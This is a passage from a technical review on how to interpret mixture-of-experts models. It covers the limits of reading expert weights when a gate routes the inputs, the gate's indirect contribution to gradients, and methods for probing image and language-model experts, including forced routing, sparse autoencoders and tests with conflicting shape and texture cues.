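Pruning to eight features improved the mixture on every dataset, probably because the full version had overfitted. The pruned mixture matched FOX on average and is much smaller, with at most 48 feature weights across its experts, while FOX needed between 9 and 2,187 rules, depending on the dataset. The scores imply an average improvement of about 8 per cent over a single logistic regression, even with the best number of features chosen for each dataset, although the paper's text gives more than 20 per cent.

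Folino and colleagues print the weights of one mixture, which predicts the type of discharge for patients with sepsis. Each of its six experts uses four features, and together they use 20 of the 86 available. Intravenous fluid has a weight of +0.85 in one expert and −0.47 in another. Meeting the temperature criterion for severe inflammation has a weight of −0.41 in one and +0.55 in another. A doctor therefore needs to know which expert handles the patient to tell whether fluids count for or against the common type of discharge. That depends on the gate, whose weights are not printed in the example. The example is also one of the weaker models. With four features per expert, the mixture scored 0.61 on this dataset, against 0.70 for the single logistic regression.

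### Readable experts behind an unreadable gate

The design goes back to *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022). Their model also uses one expert per prediction, and they tried both linear and neural gates. With a linear gate, the whole model can be written as a list of conditions, each followed by a formula, whereas with a neural gate a person can read only the formulas. The difference mattered greatly when they predicted daily sales of the Rossmann shops from 30 features. This is regression rather than classification, but the gate plays the same role.

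| Model | Typical error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- |
| One linear model | 1,499 |
| 20 linear experts, linear gate | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts, neural gate | 671 |
| One soft decision tree | 1,181 |
| 20 soft decision trees, linear gate | 821 |
| 20 soft decision trees, neural gate | 548 |
| Ordinary neural network | 458 |

With linear experts, the linear gate closed about a fifth of the gap between one linear model and the neural network, while the neural gate closed about four fifths. So most of the improvement came from the neural gate, the only part of the model that nobody can read.

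On three classification tasks (customers leaving a telephone company, breast cancer and credit fraud), the version with a linear gate did about as well as neural networks or slightly better. But a single logistic regression reached AUCs of 0.849, 0.995 and 0.975 on these tasks, which left little room for the gate to improve the results.

Ismail and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. Fifteen participants judged whether predicted sales would rise, fall or stay the same after a change to the input. They were right 69 per cent of the time when they saw the chosen expert's weights and 42 per cent when they saw explanations from SHAP, a common method for explaining black-box models. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. Having people predict a model's behaviour is a suitable way to test faithfulness, but the two kinds of explanation were for different models. The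 SHAP explanations were for a neural network, while the expert weights came from the fully linear mixture, whose error on this task was almost three times the network's. Participants may therefore have done better with the expert weights partly because the mixture is a simpler model to predict.

In *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022) made the gate easier to read by restricting it to two features, so that one can plot them and colour the region that belongs to each tree. With three trees of at most three questions each, this model classified 68 per cent of defects in steel plates correctly. A single tree with up to four questions in a row reached 61 per cent, and a forest of 100 unrestricted trees reached 78 per cent. On five of eight datasets, the two-feature gate came within about two percentage points of a gate that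 used every feature, but on a dataset of car ratings it fell ten points behind. The comparison with other methods slightly favours the mixture, because only its settings were tuned.

Later work keeps the same general approach but changes the experts. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* extends the mixture of trees by combining different model families. *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts* (2024) routes by groups of features. On four of five education and health datasets, this version had a higher average score than a network without that restriction.

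### Logical rules for images

Images are harder, because the weight of a single pixel means little. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) first translates the features of a trained image network into named concepts, such as "grey legs". An expert then learns logical rules that use these concepts to reproduce the network's answers for some of the images. A selector, acting as the gate, decides which images the expert covers. The remaining images go to a new network, from which the procedure extracts another expert. This repeats until the experts cover at least 90 per cent of the images or the remaining network becomes too inaccurate.

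The experts can have different rules for the same class. For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules use a solid belly pattern, another's a multicoloured back and a third's grey legs. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the original network had an accuracy of 0.88. The experts reached 0.86 on the 90 per cent of images they covered, and the complete system, including the last remaining network, reached 0.84.

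Ghosh and colleagues checked the rules by setting concepts to zero. In a version extracted from a vision transformer, removing the ten most heavily weighted concepts lowered accuracy by 53 per cent, compared with 28 and 42 per cent for two models that use a single set of rules for all images. This supports the claim that the experts depend on the concepts in their rules, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, which the experts only imitate.

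A second experiment gives evidence about the original network. Its photographs usually showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the network classified 96 per cent of waterbirds correctly on water but only 67 per cent on land. For a waterbird that the network mistook for a landbird, the extracted rule included "forest". The researchers then removed background information from the network and extracted new experts from it. These experts classified 89 to 91 per cent of waterbirds correctly on either background, and their rules no longer included backgrounds. The first rule had therefore probably identified a real cause, although the researchers had put the shortcut into the data themselves. They warn that, in general, the concepts in the rules may not reflect causal effects.

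The selectors are one reason for caution. They are neural networks that take the concepts as input, so a concept can affect which expert handles an image without appearing in that expert's rule.

### The effect that expert weights leave out

For a mixture of linear experts with a softmax gate, one can calculate exactly what the expert weights leave out. Since wᵢ now stands for the weights of expert i, let vᵢ be its gate vector. A small change in x affects each expert's contribution gᵢfᵢ to the output y in two ways, by changing the expert's output and by changing its gate weight:

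∇y = Σᵢ gᵢ ∇fᵢ + Σᵢ fᵢ ∇gᵢ

For a linear expert, ∇fᵢ = wᵢ. For a softmax gate, ∇gᵢ = gᵢ(vᵢ − Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ), because an expert gains weight only if its score rises faster than the weighted average score. Substituting both and collecting terms gives

∇y = Σᵢ gᵢ wᵢ + Σᵢ gᵢ (fᵢ − y) vᵢ

The first sum is the average of the expert weights, and it is all we can learn from reading the experts. The second sum is the effect of the features through the gate. A feature raises the output through the gate if it shifts gate weight towards experts whose outputs are above the average y. *Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories* (2020), a work on statistical modelling, therefore calls the expert coefficients direct and the gate coefficients indirect.

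With two experts, the second sum simplifies to g₁g₂(f₁ − f₂)(v₁ − v₂). It is large for a feature when neither expert has almost all the weight, the experts disagree, and the gate vectors differ on that feature.

The second sum can give the gradient the opposite sign to the first. Suppose both experts have a weight of +1 on a cue x, with f₁ = x + 2 and f₂ = x − 2, and the gate vectors differ by v₁ − v₂ = −2. At x = 0, each expert has a gate weight of 0.5. The first sum is 1 and the second is 0.25 × 4 × (−2) = −2, so the gradient is −1. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −0.52, because the gate moves weight to the expert with the lower output. Someone who read only the experts' weights would expect the output to rise.

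In other models the second sum hardly matters. Ismail and colleagues give a mixture of two linear experts that predicts electricity use from three earlier readings. The choice of expert depends mostly on the oldest reading, on which the two gate weights are 0.90 and 0.08. But the experts are almost the same, with weights on the three readings of −0.049, −0.29 and 1.17 in one, and −0.081, −0.23 and 1.13 in the other. If all three readings equal 1, the predictions are 0.831 and 0.819. The choice of expert therefore makes almost no difference to the prediction.

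Some published methods calculate only the first sum. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) scores each connection in a program's graph separately for each selected expert, then averages the scores using the gate weights. If the experts' scores are gradients, the result is Σᵢ gᵢ∇fᵢ. The paper calls this explanation faithful to the model's computation, but the explanation omits connections that matter because they change the gate weights.

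The same formula holds for mixtures of probabilities, with each expert's probability in place of fᵢ and the gradient of that probability in place of wᵢ. For ordinary decision trees, the first sum is zero almost everywhere, because a tree's output changes only when the input crosses a split. So with a softmax gate, the whole gradient of a mixture of trees comes from the gate.

### Two experts that ignore the input

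In the extreme case, the experts have no weights at all, like the two experts with fixed probabilities for "orange" in the earlier example. Let one expert always output +1 and the other always −1, where a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "elephant". The gate reads a single cue x and gives the two experts scores of vx and 0. The first expert's gate weight is then 1 / (1 + exp(−vx)), and the output is

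y = g₁ − g₂ = tanh(vx/2)

With v = 2, the output is 0.76 at x = 1 and −0.76 at x = −1. The cue determines every answer, but none of the experts has a weight on it.

We also cannot tell from the predictions alone whether an expert or the gate uses the cue. If the first expert gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0, the mixture's probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + exp(−vx)). A single logistic regression expert with weight v on the cue has the same formula. The two classifiers therefore agree on every input, even though the mixture uses the cue only in its gate.

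Mixtures of this kind are common in statistics. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, call a mixture "simple" if the input affects only the gate, and they interpret the gate's coefficients directly. In their two-component example, the gate's coefficient for being male is 2.79. Gate coefficients describe changes in log odds, so a man's odds of belonging to the second component are exp(2.79), or about 16, times a woman's. The gate's coefficients can thus explain such a model well.

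The gradient can also be close to zero for a cue that entirely determines the answer. In the example with v = 2, it is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, where the output has almost reached its maximum and a small change in the cue barely affects it. The section on removing experts therefore measures the gate's share for a larger change in a cue.

### Gradients under top-1 routing

The mixtures in Folino et al., Ismail et al. and Brüggenjürgen et al. all use only the top expert when making a prediction. Within the region where expert k has the highest gate score, the output is fₖ(x) and its gradient is wₖ, with no gate term. At the border with another expert's region, the output can jump by the difference between the two experts' outputs, and the gradient does not exist.

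With the two constant experts, top-1 routing outputs −1 for every negative x and +1 for every positive x. The gradient is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where the output jumps from −1 to +1. As v grows, a softmax gate approaches this step, and its output changes within an ever narrower interval around zero. A test that takes the gradient at actual inputs will almost never sample that interval.

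Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, but this does not solve the problem. For a smooth model, the sum equals the total change in the output. In the example, the gradients between x = −1 and x = 1 add up to 0, while the output changes by 2. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured this kind of discrepancy on 60 questions in a language model with top-k routing. The discrepancy stayed large and unstable as the number of steps increased, because the model chose its experts anew at each step. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) reports a related result for using derivatives to predict the effect of replacing one expert with another. Adding an estimate of how later layers would change their choice of experts improved the predictions, while sampling the derivatives more densely left most of the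 error.

The expert's weights still describe exactly what happens within its region. They show how the output would change if the input were slightly different, as long as the input stays clear of a border. But when the alternative class lies in another expert's region, the weights alone can't explain why the input was assigned to one class and not the other. That explanation must include the condition under which the gate selected the expert. The fully linear model of Ismail and colleagues provides this condition, but a neural gate does not. Even a readable gate can mislead near a border, where Brüggenjürgen and colleagues note that a person who retraces a decision from the plotted regions may pick the wrong tree.

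### A gate that recognised the digits by itself

Training can produce constant experts like those in the example. Elazar and Taylor (2022), in *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability*, set out to check the claims of Ismail and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their gate was a ResNet-18, which can easily recognise digits. It assigned each image one of 16 codes, and a second network turned the code into a linear expert with a weight for every pixel and class.

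They first trained this model only to classify correctly and keep its weights small. This training does not favour experts that read the digit over a gate that recognises it and selects an expert with a fixed answer. In the trained model, each expert gave one fixed class whatever the image, and the gate did all the recognition.

Judging by their weights, these experts did not look constant at first. Each had strongly negative weights on the background pixels for one class. Background pixels always have the value −1 here, so multiplying them by these weights adds a fixed positive amount to that class's score. Someone who took the heavily weighted pixels to be the expert's cue would wrongly conclude that it used the edges of the image.

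To prevent this, Elazar and Taylor gave each expert a linear routing function, which learns to output 1 for images that the neural gate sends to that expert and 0 for images with a different code. The neural gate is trained to match these functions, which discourages divisions of the images that no linear function can reproduce. After training, the linear functions can replace the neural gate, and the model then mixes the eight highest-scoring experts. With this change, the experts used the digits as cues, and some specialised in variants such as digits that slant left or right.

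Limiting the model to a few simple experts made it less accurate. With 16 experts, it classified 95.63 per cent of test images correctly using the neural gate and 96.46 per cent using the linear functions. Accuracy with the neural gate rose to 98.10 per cent with 256 experts and 98.76 per cent with 65,536. When the codes could vary continuously, so that every image could have its own expert, accuracy reached 99.41 per cent, about the level of an ordinary neural network. The 16-expert model with the neural gate made about seven times as many errors.

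The neural gate was not useful at the smallest size. A mixture of 16 linear experts with linear routing functions, trained directly without any neural network, scored 97.56 per cent. With thousands of experts, this mixture overfitted and its accuracy stopped improving. The version with neural networks did better there, but that is too many experts for anyone to inspect.

A linear gate makes the problem visible but does not prevent it. If a linear gate selects among experts that each give a fixed answer, the model is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights are all in the gate. Readers can see this if they inspect the gate as well as the experts, but they would still be mistaken if they looked only at the experts.

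### Correlated features, units and the number of experts

Individual coefficients can mislead even when both sets of weights are visible. If two features always have equal values, then weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 all produce the same predictions, so the data cannot show which is right. The same problem arises with images if a cat's outline and fur always appear together. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* excludes exact copies by assuming that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Near-copies are more common in practice, and they make weights unstable from one training run to the next. Pruning can hide this problem by keeping only one feature of a correlated pair, which makes the other seem irrelevant.

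A gate can make this worse, because each expert learns mostly from its own part of the data. Features that vary independently across the whole dataset may move together within one expert's region, or hardly vary. The background pixels in MNIST never vary at all, so their weights only shift the expert's output by a constant.

The size of a weight also depends on the feature's unit. A weight of 0.002 per gram is the same as 2 per kilogram, so a pruning rule that keeps the largest weights gives different results in different units unless the features are first put on a common scale. The usual remedy is to multiply each weight by the feature's standard deviation. In a mixture, one must choose whether to calculate this over the whole dataset or only over the inputs that reach the expert. If a gate sends only patients over 80 to one expert, using the standard deviation of age across the whole hospital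 will exaggerate the importance of age within that expert. Gate weights and expert weights are not directly comparable either, since gate weights change the log odds between experts and expert weights change the output. The factor gᵢ(fᵢ − y) in the gradient converts gate weights to the scale of the output, but it differs from input to input.

Even in a successful model, an expert can give the highest weight to the wrong feature. Ismail and colleagues created synthetic data in which the correct output was the first feature for some inputs, the second for others and the third for the rest. With either a linear or a neural gate, most inputs of each kind went to a separate expert. Each expert also gave the highest weight to the right feature when the gate was linear, but with the neural gate, the expert for the first feature gave the highest weight to the second. The researchers could recognise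 the error because they had written the rule, which is rarely known for real data.

Finally, the more experts a model has, the less of it anyone can read. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues recommend two to five trees with at most three questions each. On the Rossmann data, however, accuracy improved until there were about 40 linear experts. With 30 features, that means 1,200 expert weights and about as many in a linear gate. Elazar and Taylor describe adding experts as a gradual move from understanding the whole model to understanding single predictions, since each expert then covers a smaller region. When a region is so small that its inputs are nearly alike, a constant answer is almost as good as a linear formula, and the classification depends more on where the gate places the borders between regions.

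## Finding which cue a deep expert responds to

A linear expert's weights apply to named features, such as age or intravenous fluid. A deep expert has several layers of its own and usually receives the output of earlier layers, so its weights apply to unnamed channels. Researchers therefore have to find its cues by experiment, feeding it chosen inputs and measuring its response.

### Why a deep expert's weights are hard to read

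Even if the channels were named, the size of a weight in one layer of a deep expert would mean little without the other layers. In many deep experts, a hidden neuron computes ReLU(w·x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the expert's output unchanged, because ReLU(2a) / 2 = ReLU(a). Large weights can also cancel. If an expert's only two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and have outgoing weights of +5 and −5, x has no effect on the expert's output.

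The effect of one cue can also depend on another. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(outline + fur − 1), where each cue is 1 if it is a cat's and 0 if not. The neuron outputs 1 when both cues are a cat's and 0 otherwise. The two weights are equal, but changing the outline has no effect on the output when the image has no cat fur.

Single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give the usual explanation, called superposition, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, from a few neurons of a language model. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while ordinary models usually needed more. The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because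 the search for the best neurons covered every expert in every layer and, for each expert, used only the words that the gate sent there.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a language model, MoE-X, to reduce superposition. It uses ReLU in its experts and a gate that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. They tested it on records of chess games, where the board position provides known properties to look for. Using ReLU instead of a smoother function cut the number of neurons active at a time in the two selected experts from about 4,091 to about 166, out of 4,096. The score for reconstructing the board from the neurons rose from 0.73 in a standard mixture to 0.84, and ReLU alone accounted for most of the gain. But the score for how well the best single neurons matched properties of the board hardly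 changed, from 0.424 to 0.428. Image classifiers probably have less to gain, since convolutional experts such as ResNet blocks already use ReLU.

### Strongest inputs under forced routing

A more direct method is to show an expert many images and see which ones produce its strongest responses. This requires forced routing, because otherwise the expert would process only the images the gate selected. *Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, May 2026) uses this method and several others from visual neuroscience to study convolutional mixtures.

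Each of their networks has three shared blocks of layers, then a gate and 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which run for each image. Each expert has two more blocks and three final layers that produce a vector, and the network outputs the weighted sum of the two experts' vectors. The experts are narrower when there are more of them, so every network has about 46 million parameters.

The networks learned from 100,000 unlabelled photographs in the STL10 dataset. They were trained contrastively, which means they had to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The alterations included cropping, blurring and colour changes, which discouraged the networks from relying on exact colours or the finest detail. The researchers trained each design ten times from different random seeds.

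The researchers first inspected the gate using labelled STL10 photographs of ten classes. Individual experts mostly received photographs of either animals or man-made objects, and the photographs with the highest gate scores for an expert often showed a single class, such as trucks or birds. They then forced every photograph through every expert and used the length of the output vector to measure the size of the response.

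One expert appeared to be selective for deer. When the test was repeated with THINGS, a collection of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, this expert responded most strongly to grainy images with a lot of fine detail, a property the deer photographs happened to share. THINGS could separate graininess from deer because it contains many grainy images of other objects. However, people arrived at this description by looking at the images that produced the strongest responses. To confirm it, one could add grain to a smooth photograph and check whether the response grows.

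### Predicting responses from properties of the images

To rely less on visual judgement, Tangtartharakul and Storrs used 66 properties that come with THINGS, such as "animal-related" and "metallic". These properties summarise about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. They fitted regressions that predicted an expert's gate score and response size from the properties, using one image of each of the 1,854 objects. The table shows r², the share of variation that the regression explained in images not used for fitting, and the three properties with the largest coefficients in the network with four experts.

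| Expert | Gate score: r² and main properties | Response size: r² and main properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.48: household, electronics, metallic | 0.14: electronics, black, transport |
| 1 | 0.53: animal, powdery or earthy, food | 0.13: fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animal |
| 2 | 0.54: household, transport, electronics | 0.20: transport, long and thin, electronics |
| 3 | 0.42: animal, food, body part | 0.14: animal, body part, flying or sky |

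Expert 1's gate score depended most on whether the image was related to animals, but its response size depended most on fine-grained patterns, so the gate score alone would miss the cue it responds to most. The researchers found no linear relation between gate score and response size for any expert. They conclude that the experts are tuned to shape, colour and texture more than to categories. The table supports this well for expert 1 but less well for the other three, whose main property is still a kind of object.

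The regressions also left 80 to 87 per cent of the variation in response size unexplained. One possible reason is that response size depends on properties, such as contrast, that people don't use when they compare objects. Another is that the researchers allowed only positive coefficients, so the regressions could not represent a property that makes the response smaller. The main properties therefore suggest some of the cues an expert responds to, but are far from a complete list.

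The same regression could be applied to an image classifier, but it should predict the expert's effect on the choice of class rather than the size of its response. A large response may have little effect on that choice. Suppose an expert's output has two components, and only the second affects the choice between "cat" and "elephant". An output of (10, 0.1) has a length of about 10 but adds only 0.1 to the cat-minus-elephant margin, before multiplying by the gate weight. An output of (1, 2) has a length of about 2.2 but adds 2. If the experts output class scores, the regression can predict the margin directly. The networks of Tangtartharakul and Storrs had no class scores because they weren't trained to classify.

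An expert can also represent more than the features it responds to most strongly. The researchers trained simple classifiers on each expert's output vectors to distinguish pairs of classes. For all four experts, these classifiers separated animals from man-made things well, and classes within each group somewhat less well. The pattern was very similar across experts, even though they responded most strongly to different images. An expert that responds most to grainy images may therefore still provide the information needed to tell a truck from a plane.

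Forced routing has its own drawback, because it gives experts inputs that they rarely received in training. With 16 experts and two active per image, each expert receives about an eighth of the images if the load is even. Its response to the rest may be large and arbitrary, but in normal use the gate would keep that response from affecting the output. It therefore helps to report results both for all images and for only those that the gate sends to the expert.

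### Which differences recur across seeds

If an expert's tuning were an accident of its starting weights, it would be weak evidence of what such mixtures generally learn. Expert numbers don't correspond across training runs, so Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared how the experts arrange images. For each expert, they calculated the distance between its outputs for every pair of the 1,854 THINGS images. Two experts count as similar if they tend to place the same pairs of images close together. The researchers then grouped the experts from all ten runs by this similarity.

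The experts grouped best into two clusters. One responded most to animals, organic things and irregular textures, and the other to man-made objects with regular geometry. The same division predominated with 4, 8 and 16 experts, so it isn't simply a result of each image using two of four experts.

This is good evidence that a broad division recurs, but it doesn't identify the cue behind it. Animals tend to have irregular textures and man-made objects tend to have straight edges, so either texture or shape could produce the two clusters. The method also compared only groupings into 2 to 15 clusters, so it could not have found that all the experts belonged in a single cluster. Finer preferences, such as the one for grainy images, may differ between runs even when two experts arrange the images similarly.

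The authors note that other training objectives may produce different specialisations. They used a small training set and kept the total size of the network fixed, whereas adding experts usually makes a model larger. For classifiers, the study is most useful as evidence about method, because it shows that gate scores and expert responses can indicate different cues. It is still unknown whether a supervised classifier's experts would specialise in the same way.

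### Automatic labels for language-model experts

There is more reason for optimism about interpreting experts in language models. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts in these models perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than specialising in broad subjects or processing particular words.

Their method corrects one weakness of forced routing. They measured an expert's activity on a word as its gate weight times the length of its output, gᵢ‖fᵢ‖, which is zero whenever the gate does not select the expert. For each expert, they gave a language model the 20 passages with the highest activity and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and the model wrote a one-sentence label. A second language model then used the label to pick out, from a set of 20 passages, the 10 on which the expert was active.

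Most experts reached an F1 score above 0.8, and the average was higher in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.49 that Lasy and colleagues found when predicting which passages reach an expert. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 here, because half the passages are positive, but gave only 0.26 in their test.

To check whether the labelled experts affect the output, the researchers wrote new prompts for each expert, with a trigger word that should activate it and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". They tested 30 experts in the OLMoE model with 20 prompts each, and ranked every expert in the layer by how much it added to the target word's score. In most cases the expected expert ranked first or at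 least in the top eight.

The top-eight criterion is weak, because OLMoE runs only eight of a layer's 64 experts for each word, so any selected expert with a positive contribution meets it. As a control, the researchers tested each expert on prompts written for other experts, and in 80 per cent of cases the gate did not select it. If the gate used all experts equally, chance alone would give 87.5 per cent, so this result is informative only in contrast with the prompts written for each expert, on which the gate selected it consistently. That contrast supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert is active and what it promotes. The researchers call their evidence causal, but they measured contributions without removing any expert, and they recommend checking labels by ablation.

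The activity measure transfers directly to any mixture with gate weights, including image classifiers, but the labels transfer less well. A model that described the top STL10 photographs of the supposed deer expert would probably have written "deer". In the language experiment, the researchers could write a new prompt containing the expected trigger. The equivalent for images is a picture in which only the suspected cue has changed. The target would be a class, and an expert that promotes "cat" could be using outline, fur or both.

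### Sparse autoencoders

Giving each expert a single label assumes that it has only one role. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's output as a few active features from a large dictionary, allow for an expert having several roles. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to calculate how much each expert contributes to each feature.

If y is the output of the expert layer, the activation of an active feature is a = e·y + b, where e is a vector of weights and b a constant. Since y is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs,

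a = Σᵢ gᵢ (e·fᵢ) + b

so the activation divides exactly into one part per expert and the constant. Suppose three experts have gate weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the products e·fᵢ are 1, 4 and −0.5, and b is 0. The parts are 0.5, 1.2 and −0.1, which add up to 1.6. The second expert contributes most to the feature, although the first has more weight.

Zhuo and colleagues applied this to three layers of a language model with 128 experts per layer, eight of them active for each word, counting only positive parts. In the middle layer of the three, the highest gate weight averaged 0.23, while the largest share of a feature's activation averaged 0.51. An expert "dominates" a feature if its average share is at least 20 per cent. Of about a million features in that layer, 62 per cent had exactly one dominant expert and 23 per cent had two.

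Features dominated by the same expert often shared a theme. A language model classified 87 per cent of the features sampled from one expert as concerning Java programming, compared with 2 per cent of features from the other experts. Another expert specialised in code for web pages. But one expert combined algorithms with exercise and health, which fits Lasy and colleagues' finding that experts can serve unrelated topics.

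This method should transfer to classifiers more easily than automatic labels would. The equation holds for any layer that outputs a weighted sum of its experts, including the convolutional layers of Pavlitska and colleagues, where one could apply it at each location in the feature maps. The method would require training an autoencoder on the layer under study. The autoencoder does not reconstruct the output perfectly, and it can split one feature into several or merge one into another. Even if we can divide a feature exactly among experts, we still don't know how much it affects the class, because that depends on later layers. A feature labelled "fur" might also respond to a cat's outline instead, if the two always appear together.

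### Newer evidence on shape and texture

Images with conflicting cues can help show whether an expert responds to fur or outline. Geirhos and colleagues popularised this method with images such as a cat with elephant skin, but their conclusion that image networks favour texture now needs qualifying. They tested older networks, and later studies have found problems with the images and with what people inferred from them.

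Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the images don't show both cues clearly. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape's class for 4 per cent of the images and the texture's for 21 per cent, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither cue. The usual score leaves out those answers, because it is the share of shape answers among answers that match either cue. A network with 80 per cent shape answers and 20 per cent texture answers scores 0.8, and so does one with 8 and 2 per cent. Kim and colleagues made clearer images of shapes and textures and scored each cue separately.

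The original images also have texture in the background, so the texture covers a larger area than the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the background texture and found that shape scores rose consistently and substantially across 86 networks, although the shapes had not changed.

Even with perfect images, a conflict between two cues shows only the model's preference, meaning which cue wins when they disagree. It doesn't show how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on each cue, which is reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, describes a model's higher shape score as a shift in preference and not as proof that the model relies less on texture.

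Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks rely on each cue by suppressing one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28 per cent. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training method, the same architecture kept 62 per cent on the 6×6 grid, so the result depends heavily on training.

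These percentages are comparable only if each change removes a similar amount of information about the class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues therefore estimated this loss, or damage, separately (*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, 2026). Using simple image features that don't come from the tested networks, they calculated J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage is 1 − J(changed)/J(original), so a fall in J from 4 to 1 counts as 0.75. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion of shape. This suggests that these networks rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

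Matching the damage explains only part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues also used different transformations, and even at example settings where the damage was not matched, the convolutional networks kept 68 per cent of their accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after distortion. Their measure of damage also depends on which image features are chosen. Whether image networks rely more on shape or texture currently has no general answer, so we can't assume one for the experts in a mixture.

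### Testing an expert with conflicting cues

Four versions of an image, combining each of two outlines with each of two textures, are enough for a basic test of an expert that outputs class scores. Forced routing lets every expert process all four. The table gives invented cat-minus-elephant margins for two of the experts in the cat example, and its second row repeats the values from that example.

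| Image | Shape expert A | Texture expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat outline, cat fur | +4 | +3 |
| Cat outline, elephant skin | +2 | −1 |
| Elephant outline, cat fur | −2 | +1 |
| Elephant outline, elephant skin | −4 | −3 |

Changing the outline shifts the shape expert's margin by 6 points, and changing the texture shifts it by 2. For the texture expert, the outline shifts the margin by 2 points and the texture by 4. Both experts therefore use both cues, although on the two conflicting images each follows only the cue it is named after. In a real expert, the effect of the outline might differ between the two textures, as it does for the neuron that needs both outline and fur. A single score for shape preference would then be misleading.

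The same four images can also show how the gate responds if the gate weights are recorded under normal routing. Suppression tests also need to separate the gate's response from the experts'. If blurring an image makes the gate choose different experts, accuracy may fall because of that change and not because any expert relies on texture. Holding the gate weights fixed, as in the recolouring test, removes that effect.

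An expert inside a deep network has no margin of its own, but one can compare its output vectors across images. If the outputs for a cat with elephant skin are closest to those for ordinary cats, the vectors mainly reflect the outline. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) used nearest neighbours in this way to test two learned parts of a network's representation, one for content and one for style. On images whose shape and texture came from different classes, neighbours tended to share the shape's class in the content part and the texture's class in the style part. But texture matches were frequent in both parts, so a representation that groups images by shape can still contain texture information that later layers can use.

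## Building experts that are limited to particular cues

Testing an expert with conflicting images shows which cues it uses after training. Designers can also limit the cues available to an expert, so that part of the answer is known in advance. For example, an expert that receives only an animal's silhouette cannot respond to its fur. There are several ways to limit experts, but most guarantee less than restricting the input to a silhouette.

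### Four kinds of built-in bias

An inductive bias is a built-in limit or tendency that makes a model learn some patterns rather than others. The table lists four ways to give an expert an inductive bias.

| Design | Example | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the input | Supply only the silhouette | A change that leaves the silhouette the same cannot change the expert's output |
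| Restrict the function | Allow only a linear formula or a shallow tree | The expert cannot learn more complex relations between its inputs |
| Choose an architecture with a tendency | Use a convolutional network, which starts from small patches | Nothing about cues, although some patterns become easier to learn |
| Pretrain on one cue | Train first on images in which only texture indicates the class | Nothing, once later training changes the weights |

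Restricting an expert's input is the only reliable way to rule out a cue, and it works fully only if nothing correlated with the cue remains in the input. Suppose an expert receives the shape of an animal's ears but not its fur, and the two indicate the same class in 90 per cent of photographs. If the expert follows the ears, its answers also match the class indicated by the fur in 90 per cent of photographs. The expert responds to ears, since changing the fur alone would never affect it, but its answers still carry information about the fur.

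In images, such correlates are hard to remove. Suppose the designer of a forgery detector wants one expert for recognisable objects and another for fine detail, such as traces of editing. A common way to isolate fine detail is to subtract a blurred copy of the image. For a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, averaging each pixel with its neighbours gives 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. Subtracting this leaves 0, 0, −1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, which is non-zero only at the edge. The fine-detail expert therefore still receives the outline of every object. Cutting the image into large pieces and shuffling them also leaves much of the correlated information in place, as Burgert and colleagues showed in their tests.

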